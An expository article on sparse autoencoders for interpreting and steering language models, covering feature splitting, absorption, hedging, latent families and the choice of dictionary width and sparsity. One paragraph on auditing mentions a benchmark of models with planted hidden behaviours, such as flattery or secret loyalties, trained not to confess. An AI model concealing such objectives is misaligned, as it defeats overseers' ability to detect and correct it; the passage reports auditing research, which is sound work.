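# Groups of sparse autoencoder latents as the unit for steering and auditing language models

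## Sparse autoencoders, latents and families

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use SAEs to see which concepts are active in a model and to change its behaviour by turning a concept up or down. The units of an SAE are called latents. Ideally, each latent would stand for one concept that a person can name, but one concept often spreads over several latents, and a larger SAE tends to spread it over more. Some researchers have therefore begun to work with groups of related latents.

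### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer produces a list of n numbers called an activation vector, h.

Most entries of h do not have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm because only a few concepts are present at any one token. On this view, interpreting h means looking for directions, and there may be far more than n of them.

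An SAE searches for them with two learned maps. The encoder turns h into a much longer vector z:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix with n rows and m columns, b_enc is a vector of offsets, and σ is a function that leaves most entries of z at zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero; another, TopK, keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

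ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each entry z_i is the activation value of one latent. The vector d_i, which is row i of W_dec, is that latent's decoder direction: what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, give the standard training loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁

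The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term adds up the sizes of all the activation values, weighted by β. A larger β makes fewer latents fire but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every z_i and lengthening every d_i to match, so implementations either fix the length of the decoder directions or penalize it. Nothing in the loss measures meaning. The hope is that the lowest-loss description of the activations happens to be one in terms of concepts, and the problems described below arise where it is not.

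An SAE's size is given by its dictionary width m, the number of latents, and its sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of the time. L0 was below 300 in all three. Width can overstate how many latents an SAE uses. In the widest of the three, about 65% of the latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

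Latents have no labels when training ends. Researchers usually label one by collecting the texts on which it fires and asking a language model what they have in common, a method explained in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025). Many papers call the units "features". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer "latent" in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, because an investigator still has to establish whether a given unit matches anything the model itself represents.

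### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on the same model. With 512 latents, a single latent seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings, which encode binary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. With 4,096, three latents together covered the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third fired on strings that decode to ordinary ASCII text. Its pattern was not obvious until the researchers noticed its strong response to the token ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. With 16,384 latents, many more responded to base64.

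In feature splitting, several more specific latents in a wider SAE replace one latent of a narrower SAE. For example, a single base64 latent can split into three, including one for digits. These finer distinctions can be real. The digit latent gives digits a much lower weight as the next token, because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. But someone who only wants to know whether the model is reading base64 now has to find all three latents, since any one alone will miss cases. Templeton and colleagues saw the same thing at a larger scale, where one "San Francisco" latent became two and then eleven. Bricken and colleagues found that latents can merge as well as split from one width to the next, so the pattern is not a neat tree.

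Absorption is harder to spot. Suppose a model has a direction b for birds and a direction p for penguins, at right angles and each of length 1. A token about a sparrow has the activation b, and a token about a penguin has b + p, since penguins are birds. The obvious dictionary has a bird latent and a penguin latent. On penguin tokens both fire with value 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2. If the penguin latent's decoder direction instead points along b + p, the bird latent can stay at zero on penguin tokens and the reconstruction is still perfect. Only the penguin latent fires, with value √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Training favours this second arrangement because its penalty is lower. A person who inspects the bird latent will then see sparrows, gulls and owls and label it "birds", with no sign that penguins are missing.

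Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that it lowers the loss in a simple hierarchy of this kind. They also found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. One latent in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, fired on tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. Their tests on real models all used first letters, chosen because the right answer is never in doubt, so it is much less certain how often absorption occurs for a concept like toxicity. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, also describes partial absorption, in which general latents still fire weakly on the missing cases and more specific ones make up the difference.

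### Steering, probing and auditing

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations while it runs. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces h with

h' = h + λd

and the later layers compute from h' as if nothing had happened. If d is a latent's decoder direction, λ says how strongly to push the activation along it. A positive λ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Too small a push changes nothing that a reader would notice, while too large a push damages the text, which is one reason to measure fluency alongside success. In the best-known demonstration, Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

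A researcher can steer with several latents at once by replacing d with a weighted sum of their decoder directions. Steering vectors can also be made without an SAE. A common method is to average the activations on texts that show a behaviour and subtract the average on texts that do not.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict, from the activation vector alone, whether a concept is present. A k-sparse probe can use only k entries, such as the k most useful latents of an SAE. Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probes to test for splitting. In one SAE, two latents responded to tokens beginning with L, one to the capital and one to the lower-case letter, and a probe with access to two latents did markedly better than a probe with one. This suggests that the concept has more than one latent. Shi and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that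 the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

An audit investigates whether a model or dataset carries an undisclosed objective or unwanted behaviour. The auditor may question the model, inspect its latents, steer it, or combine these. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares such tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and each trained not to confess. A dataset audit happens before a model has learned the behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs of preferred and rejected answers for habits that a model would pick up from training on them.

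### What makes a family

A family is a set of latents that a researcher treats as one unit because their directions, firing patterns or effects are related. Latents in one family that cover different parts of the same concept, such as the base64 latents for letters and for digits, are called siblings. The term "family" goes back to *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which used it more narrowly. The SAEs in that paper worked on embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text, in this case a scientific abstract. A "feature family" was one general parent latent with several specific children, which fired alongside the parent but rarely alongside each other. In the wider sense, a family doesn't need a parent, and the three base64 latents form a family without one.

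Similar decoder directions can be evidence that latents belong together. The usual measure is cosine similarity, d_i · d_j / (‖d_i‖‖d_j‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away.

Co-activation, the tendency of two latents to fire on the same token or in the same text, is another sign that they belong to the same family. The result depends on whether one counts shared tokens or shared texts. A latent for base64 letters and a latent for base64 digits will seldom fire on the same token, but they will often fire in the same strings.

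Finally, latents can have similar effects on the model's output. The letter and digit latents raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, apart from digits. Effects are the most direct evidence for steering, but measuring them usually takes more work because the researcher has to intervene on the model and see what changes.

Absorption guarantees that these kinds of evidence will sometimes disagree. In the penguin example, the two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, yet the latents never fire on the same token. In the real case, the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's figure. It still supplied a similar amount of that direction because it fired about five times as strongly. A search by direction or by shared tokens could easily have missed it. Chanin and colleagues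 showed that the latent mattered by switching it off and observing that the model's preference for the correct letter dropped.

Activation patterns can also suggest a parent-child relation where none exists. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports a latent that fired only when its supposed parent fired, although their concepts were unrelated. The parent had been weakly and spuriously active on those inputs. The paper concludes that such coverage is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation, though given absorption, it doesn't seem to be strictly necessary either.

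Whether co-activation can reveal related latents also depends on the SAE's design. In a matching-pursuit SAE, the encoder picks latents one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones left over, so once a latent has fired, little remains for a latent with a similar direction to account for. When *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) applied a co-activation method to these SAEs, the graph of related latents was usually empty.

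Some latents that fire alike only appear to differ in their effects. Bricken and colleagues matched latents across two separately trained models and found a pair whose firing correlated at 0.98 but whose effects on next-token scores correlated negatively. Both fired on abbreviations of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, and both predicted the full stop that comes next. They differed on tokens implausible in that position. Once the researchers weighted effects by the tokens that actually followed, similarity in firing closely matched similarity in effects across the dictionaries.

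The case for working with families is based on splitting. Bhalla and colleagues cluster latents because a single high-level behaviour may otherwise appear as several narrow fragments. Liu and colleagues argue that using a statistical score to pick latents individually leaves out split-off latents that would steer about as well as the ones picked. But no dictionary width appears to give the correct units, so a group may be as arbitrary as the dictionary it came from. O'Neill and colleagues, who used latents to adjust literature searches, also found that intervening on whole families was about as accurate as intervening on single latents. Families beat ordinary query rewriting only when the aim was to turn a concept down. O'Neill and colleagues suggest this is because suppressing a broad concept means reaching all its parts, while promoting it may not.

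If the way a concept is split across latents depends on the dictionary, is a group of latents a better unit than a single latent? The answer may differ between steering, detection and auditing. For each use, the group must be compared with one well-chosen latent and with methods that use no latents, such as a linear probe or a difference of averages.

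## Why the split depends on the dictionary

One SAE gives base64 a single latent and a wider one gives it three. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller meaningful parts). They found that narrow SAEs leave information out and that latents in wide SAEs often do break down. These results suggest that a wider SAE doesn't just add more concepts from one fixed list. If it did, a wide enough SAE would contain the whole list, and the split would hardly matter.

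### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. They then moved latents from one SAE into another, which they call SAE stitching. An SAE's output is a sum with one term per active latent, so a researcher can add the term z_i d_i from a wider SAE to the output of a narrower one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. The error falls if the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked, and rises if the narrower SAE already had that information, because the sum then counts it twice.

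Trying every combination of latents would take far too long, so the researchers use a shortcut. For each latent in the wider SAE, they find the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7 they call the latent novel, and otherwise they call it a reconstruction latent. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the method, added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE on its own and counted the results:

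| Type of latent | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

Adding a novel latent to the narrower SAE nearly always lowered its error, and adding all 657 cut it by almost 10%. One of these latents fires on "make sure", while the closest latent in the narrower SAE fires on words like "suggest" and "note" and has a cosine similarity to it of only 0.35. On inputs where the "make sure" latent fires, the narrower SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider SAE's is 0.29 higher. The shortcut is less reliable for reconstruction latents, about a third of which also lowered the error when added.

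Since most reconstruction latents duplicate information already in the smaller SAE, the researchers swap them in instead of adding them. They link latents of the two SAEs whenever the cosine similarity passes the threshold, then swap each linked group as a whole. Most of these swaps raised the error when made alone, but nearly all of them lowered L0. In the discussion under their post, Bussmann and Leask give an example of this splitting, in which a latent for days of the week in the 768-latent SAE became separate latents for single days in the 49,152-latent SAE, along with a few that covered several days. The original latent's direction was close to the average of the single-day directions.

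A wider SAE therefore adds new information and also re-encodes what a narrower one already had, so that fewer latents fire at once. Width seems to matter more than chance. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold, compared with 57% when they matched the 1,536-latent SAE against the 768-latent one.

The similarity threshold differs between models. On two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, adding a latent started to do harm at a similarity of about 0.4. Bussmann and Leask call their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. A rule that counts two latents as versions of the same concept when their similarity exceeds a threshold would need a new threshold for each model.

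They also tried to build a more complete dictionary by collecting the novel latents from SAEs of many widths and retraining the decoder. With 40,214 latents, this dictionary reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But far more latents fired at once. A collection of 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. Weakening the sparsity penalty on an ordinary SAE also lowers error and raises L0, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from combining latents across widths.

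### Taking a latent apart

Some latents in the wider SAEs were close to several latents in the narrower one. Splitting can't explain this, because each new latent would come from a single old one. Leask and colleagues illustrate their proposed explanation with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent every coloured shape with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and two of them fire on a blue square. A larger SAE has room for nine latents, one for each combination, so only the "blue square" latent fires. The nine-latent dictionary is sparser, so training favours it, even though it contains no new information and no latent for "blue".

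To look for such combinations in a real SAE, the researchers trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It learned to reconstruct each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four at a time. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

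The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. This suggests that the latents of a wide SAE are, to a fair degree, combinations of the latents of a narrow one.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, which leaves plenty of room for something specific to Einstein that no mixture of scientist, German and celebrity captures. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked that latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the other four candidates were random latents, so a rough match was often enough. A meta-SAE also has its own width and sparsity setting, and nothing suggests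 that its meta-latents are any more final than the latents it was trained on.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width yields a unique and complete set of atomic units, and they advise trying SAEs of several widths on the task at hand. No width did best across their own tests. When they predicted a label from the single best latent, the relation between width and accuracy differed across eight datasets. When they removed a concept by switching off up to 50 latents, wider SAEs tended to isolate it less well, though not at every step. They studied only two small models, and none of their SAEs had close to the millions of latents in those used on Claude 3 Sonnet.

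### Why training splits concepts

The penguin example in the previous section showed that absorbing one concept into another can lower the training loss. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) generalises this point. Dorrell drops the encoder and sets the activations to the non-negative values that minimise the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty, with every decoder direction fixed at length 1. This is an idealised SAE whose encoder never makes a mistake. Dorrell then asks which sets of latents can be optimal, meaning that no small adjustment lowers the loss.

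For two latents i and j that are each silent on some inputs, one necessary condition comes down to this:

1 − cos(d_i, d_j) must lie within the range of z_j / μ_j on inputs where z_i = 0

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions and μ_j is the average activation of latent j over all inputs. Suppose latent i represents dogs and latent j represents labradors. Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador latent is inactive whenever the dog latent is. The range then contains only 0, and the condition holds only if the cosine similarity is exactly 1, which would make the two latents identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a general latent and a more specific one that fires only alongside it.

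The SAE can either drop the dog latent and have one latent per breed, which is splitting, or keep the dog latent but stop it from firing on labradors, which is absorption. Dorrell regards absorption as splitting in which one of the pieces means "any other dog". If a narrower dictionary has a dog latent but no latent to spare for labradors, the optimum mixes the labrador direction into the dog latent, an effect close to what other researchers call hedging.

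This fits what Chanin and colleagues found for latents that track a token's first letter. For each letter, they trained an ordinary probe and picked out the latents that best matched it. They then looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of those latents activated, and switched off other latents to see whether one of them was supplying the letter. Their absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. The effect persisted at every width and sparsity they tried, as one would expect if the training objective causes it. Nested dictionaries, which train several widths inside one SAE, are an attempt to change that objective.

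Dorrell also checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test, or about 14 million pairs. No pair violated the condition on the kind of web text used in training. Some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and these violations tended to be hierarchical. For example, one latent that responded to islands and beaches in web text responded to nested indentation in code, where it fired only alongside a more general latent for stray spaces and indentation. The relations between latents thus depend on the training data as well as on the width, and a family found on one kind of text may look different on another.

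The penalty can be reduced as in the penguin example whenever two latents with different directions fire on the same input. If their values are z₁ and z₂, a new latent that points along their joint contribution, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, can replace both at a lower penalty, because the length of that vector is less than z₁ + z₂. So as the dictionary grows and has latents to spare, adding one for the combination always lowers the penalty. This holds for any two concepts that occur together, related or not, so it applies to the blue square as well as the penguin.

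The argument implies that a wide enough dictionary has one latent per ray of data. A ray is a half-line starting from the decoder's offset b_dec, so activations that differ only in their distance from that point can share a latent. Activations very close to the offset need no latent. Widening a narrow dictionary toward this limit keeps refining the categories, and Dorrell finds no natural stopping point at the level of human concepts.

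Real SAEs are a long way from the limit because they have far fewer latents than training activations, and their encoders can't choose activation values freely. Dorrell's conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, and the checks covered only pairs and small sets of latents. The theory is better evidence for the direction in which training pushes SAEs than for how far any particular SAE has moved in that direction.

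### One attribute, ten latents

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found splitting even where they could see no natural divisions like breeds of dog or days of the week. They studied indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

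Because Makelov and colleagues wrote the prompts, they knew all three attributes of each one and could build a dictionary directly. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations of the prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average to get a vector. They could then change the name order in the model's activations by subtracting one vector and adding another. In at least 80% of cases, the model made the same prediction as when they copied in activations from a prompt with the other order.

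They also trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on activations from the same task. Splitting was clearest at an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that helps copy the right name to the end of the sentence. There the SAEs consistently spread name order over many latents, often ten or more. Each latent fired on a small group of prompts with the same name order. The groups hardly overlapped, and the researchers found no clear meaning in them. SAEs trained from different random starts or on different prompts learned name-order latents that were more alike than chance would produce, so overfitting to one training run can't fully explain the splitting.

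To see how this could happen, Makelov and colleagues built a toy dataset of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with no subdivisions within either cloud. The clouds are centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 2 and the noise has variance 1 in every dimension. The clouds barely overlap, and a person would want one latent for each. The researchers calculated the lowest training loss that an SAE with those two latents can reach.

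They compared the best two-latent SAE with an untrained SAE of 1,000 latents. The untrained SAE's encoder directions were random points from the same two clouds, scaled down, and its decoder directions were the same vectors scaled to length 1. A shared negative offset made each latent fire only on points well aligned with it. This random SAE had a lower loss than the two-latent SAE at every strength of the sparsity penalty they compared, up to the point where the two-latent SAE hardly fired. They estimated the losses for unlimited data, so the advantage doesn't come from memorising a sample. When they trained SAEs with many latents on these points, those SAEs also ended up with many active latents.

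This is less surprising given the size of the noise. The squared length of μ is 4, while the squared length of the noise averages 100. Knowing which cloud a point belongs to therefore leaves about 96% of its squared length unexplained, and a large set of extra directions can explain some of that. In Dorrell's terms, hardly any two points in a noisy cloud lie on the same ray. Dividing a concept into pieces can thus improve an SAE's training objective even when the pieces correspond to nothing.

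### What splitting does to a test on one latent

Many tests score latents one at a time and keep those above a cutoff. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work out how splitting affects such a score. They want to know which latents steer attention, and they read this from the weights, without running the model on text. An attention head compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from others to decide where to look. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the head's query matrix W_Q gives the latent's contribution to the query, and its score against another latent j is

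s = (d W_Q) · k_j / √d_head

where k_j is the contribution of latent j to the key and d_head is the number of dimensions the head uses.

Suppose a vector x plays some role in attention, and a single latent with decoder direction x has score s. If a wider SAE divides x between two latents, with directions αx and (1 − α)x, their scores are αs and (1 − α)s because the formula is linear. If it divided x into ten equal pieces, each would score s/10. Each latent looks less important after the split, even though the model hasn't changed.

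A cutoff can make the loss much worse. Liu and Deng call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten highest-scoring targets take more than 95% of its attention in a simulated competition among all the latents in the dictionary. The competition uses the softmax function, which turns scores into shares by exponentiating them. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 latents, ten targets have equally high scores, and all the others score zero. If the ten receive 98% of the attention at full score, halving their scores leaves them with about 11%, so both halves of the concept would fall far below the cutoff.

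The derivation ignores normalisation. Liu and Deng's procedure first rescales each decoder direction to a standard size, so two pieces that both pointed exactly along x would each get the full score. But pieces of a real concept usually point in different directions. A piece at an angle θ to x has only a fraction cos θ of its length along x, and the part of its score that comes from x shrinks by that factor. For two equal pieces at right angles that add up to x, the factor is 0.71. Switching a latent off involves no such rescaling, so it removes only what that latent contributes, and the latents for the other pieces still supply the rest.

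About 54% of the latents Liu and Deng examined in Gemma-2-9B were query specialists, compared with about 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, whose SAEs were twice as wide. They suggest dilution as one possible reason for the gap, along with others such as stiffer competition in a larger dictionary, but they didn't measure how much splitting contributes.

The derivation also assumes that the latents that split a concept fire together. But latents for base64 letters and digits fire on different tokens, as do latents for the days of the week. A latent for Monday may pass every test of its behavior on Mondays and still miss most of the concept of a day of the week. The scores won't reveal this gap, because the tests leave out the other days.

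### Whether the finer latents are real

The finer latents could still reflect distinctions the model makes, rather than artefacts of the dictionary. The model has to treat Monday and Tuesday differently to predict text well, and a dictionary with a single weekday latent would hide that. The "make sure" latent picked up information that the narrower SAE had lost. Makelov and colleagues don't consider even the ten name-order latents a clear failure, since name order may not belong to the best sparse description of what the model computes. They point out that different dictionaries can be about equally useful. For instance, a dictionary could describe a name with a gender vector plus a small correction, or with several vectors that each stand for a small group of names.

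Another supervised dictionary provides some evidence for the simpler description of name order. It had a separate vector for each name in each position, which would have suited a model that stores order differently for different names. But its vectors came close to a name vector plus an order vector shared across names, as in the original dictionary. At least in this task, the extra detail seems to come from the SAE.

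The number of latents generally doesn't show what the model uses. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, a standard SAE used 593 latents for a single high-variance direction, although disturbing that direction had no effect on the model's output beyond the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations used only two latents for it. Similarly, Dorrell points out that an optimal dictionary splits "dog" into breeds whether or not the model has a general concept of a dog, so finding only breeds isn't evidence that the concept is missing.

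Better evidence would come from checking whether the pieces fire together, as a commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post suggested. Pieces that rarely do may be distinct alternatives under a broader concept, while pieces that usually do may be coordinates of one continuous space, as when a model represents a concept along a curve. Shi and colleagues report that some studies recover the same subspace from different training runs even when the individual directions within it change. In those cases, a group of latents would be more reproducible than any of its members.

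## Choosing the dictionary width

No dictionary width gives the correct units. Wide dictionaries tend to split and absorb concepts, while narrow ones tend to blend them, which is called hedging. A badly chosen L0 can cause similar blending at any width. The best width depends on the task and the available computing power.

### What changes as an SAE widens

The effect of width is easiest to see in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a set of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Most layers have SAEs of only one or two widths, but one middle layer of the 2B model and one of the 9B model each have six, doubling from 16,384 latents (2^14) to 524,288 (2^19). The researchers used the same sparsity penalties at every width.

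These are JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own threshold and outputs zero below it. The penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their values. Counting them doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. In the penguin example, using one latent in place of two cuts the count from 2 to 1, a larger reduction than under the older penalty.

At a given L0, the wider SAEs reconstructed activations better. Lieberum and colleagues measured this mainly by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output and checking how much worse the model predicted the next token. The narrowest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion, so some of the improvement from the first doubling in width may come from the extra data.

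Latents also fire less often as the dictionary grows. The firing frequencies of all the latents add up to L0, so the average latent fires on a fraction L0/m of tokens. In one part of the ladder, where L0 was about 50, that is one token in 330 for the narrowest SAE and one in 10,500 for the widest. Collecting 100 examples of an average latent would take about 33,000 tokens with the narrowest SAE and a million with the widest. Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fire extremely often at every width. These raise the average, so a typical latent probably fires even less often than these figures suggest.

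Some latents stop firing altogether. They then get no training signal from the reconstruction error, so they tend to stay dead unless the training method includes a way to revive them. The nominal width can therefore overstate how many latents an investigator can use, as it does for the widest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE.

The encoder and decoder matrices both grow in proportion to width, so the widest SAE has about 32 times as many parameters as the narrowest. Training an SAE with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At 4,096 tokens per batch, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day, and repeating the training at several sparsity settings multiplies that time. Saving the activations for one layer of the 9B model took about 100 tebibytes of disk space, whatever the width of the SAE. People who download a finished SAE can skip the training and storage,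 but they still have to run the SAE and label its latents.

Wider SAEs reconstruct activations better, but Lieberum and colleagues warn against choosing the widest feasible SAE for that reason alone. A wide SAE may use its extra latents for combinations like the blue square, and they considered it unclear whether that helps or harms later uses.

### Hedging and the choice of L0

The earlier example of bird and penguin directions, at right angles and each of length 1, also shows what goes wrong in a narrow dictionary. Suppose the SAE has only one latent, and 40% of tokens are about penguins, 40% are about other birds, and the rest are about neither.

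If the latent's decoder points along the bird direction, the latent reconstructs other bird tokens perfectly but misses the penguin part of every penguin token, for an average squared error of 0.4. If it points halfway between bird and penguin, the latent reconstructs penguin tokens perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 on each other bird token, so the average falls to 0.2. The best direction is about 32 degrees from the bird direction, with an average error of about 0.15.

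An SAE with too few latents mixes correlated concepts into the latents it has, which is called hedging. For example, training would produce a latent that is mostly "bird" and partly "penguin". This latent fires on all the right tokens, unlike in absorption, where the bird latent doesn't fire on penguins. But steering with the hedged latent also pushes the model towards penguins.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show in *Sparse but Wrong* (2026) that an SAE with plenty of latents can make the same mistake if too few of them are allowed to fire at once. They built artificial activations from five concepts whose directions were at right angles to each other. Each concept was present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. The first concept was correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated.

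An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered the concepts exactly. The researchers then started an SAE from this solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from the solution. The latents for the other four concepts each took on some of the first concept's direction. They took on a negative amount of it when the correlation was made negative, and the latents did not mix concepts when there was no correlation.

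Negative mixing could be widespread in language, because most pairs of concepts rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter concept. Steering with such a latent might push activations in a direction unlike anything the model encountered in training.

Mixing could also create false families. In the five-concept example, four latents each pick up a little of the first concept's direction, so their decoder directions have positive cosine similarity to one another, even though the four corresponding concepts are uncorrelated and at right angles. Someone who grouped latents by direction could mistake this similarity, which comes from a badly set L0, for a relationship between the concepts.

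Reconstruction error won't reveal the problem. In a larger test with 50 concepts, 11 of which were present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by their reconstruction at a given sparsity, which here would have led them to choose the SAE with the wrong directions. The better reconstruction of wider Gemma Scope SAEs is therefore weak evidence that their latents match the model's concepts better.

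At an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed. An L0 of 18 was too high and also led to mixed latents, though many were still correct.

The right L0 depends on the width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 concepts, they expected it to represent the 25 most frequent ones. About 7.6 of those were present on average, and the latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, well below the 11 that suited the full-sized SAE. They still contained some of the missing concepts, since a good L0 can't make up for too few latents. If language models behave similarly, comparing two widths at the same L0 puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

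Nobody knows the true number of active concepts in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check. They take the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions and average it:

c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs i < j

Mixing makes unrelated latents share components, which should raise this average. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0, including for the 25-latent SAE.

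They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0 values. In both models the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing performance on more than 100 classification tasks also peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low.

The check is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and its minimum wasn't at the L0 with the best probing score. The experiments covered only a few layers of small models, and the artificial data was built with every concept as a linear direction.

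Some evidence favors setting L0 too high rather than too low. In an artificial setup, SAEs that started training with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 still learned the right concepts, while SAEs that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered. On Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU SAEs also lost less probing accuracy at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch during training and then use one threshold for all latents. A likely reason is that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others, and JumpReLU's separate thresholds can adjust for each latent.

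### How much width matters on real tasks

Larger SAEs reconstruct activations better, but their scores on the downstream tasks in *SAEBench* often level off or get worse, according to the summary in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026). The scores of Matryoshka SAEs, a nested design described below, instead hold steady or improve as the dictionary grows. Where labelled data exist, a linear probe on the raw activations often does at least as well as SAE latents.

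Width hardly matters in some uses. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used SAE latents to find gaps in training data. A language model first judged which latents were relevant to a task, such as detecting toxic requests. The researchers then looked for relevant latents that fired on a large reference dataset but not on their small starting dataset. They generated new examples to activate these missing latents and fine-tuned a model on the result.

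They tested the toxicity classifier on 2,853 real user queries, about 7% of them toxic. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, as a percentage. A classifier that guessed at random would get about 7, and one trained without the new examples got 39. The researchers varied the SAE's width and K, the number of latents allowed to fire on each token:

| Latents | K | Reconstruction error | Score |
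|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 20 | 0.169 | 59.7 |
| 65,536 | 20 | 0.159 | 62.6 |
| 131,072 | 20 | 0.155 | 62.7 |
| 65,536 | 10 | 0.182 | 61.6 |
| 65,536 | 40 | 0.138 | 62.9 |

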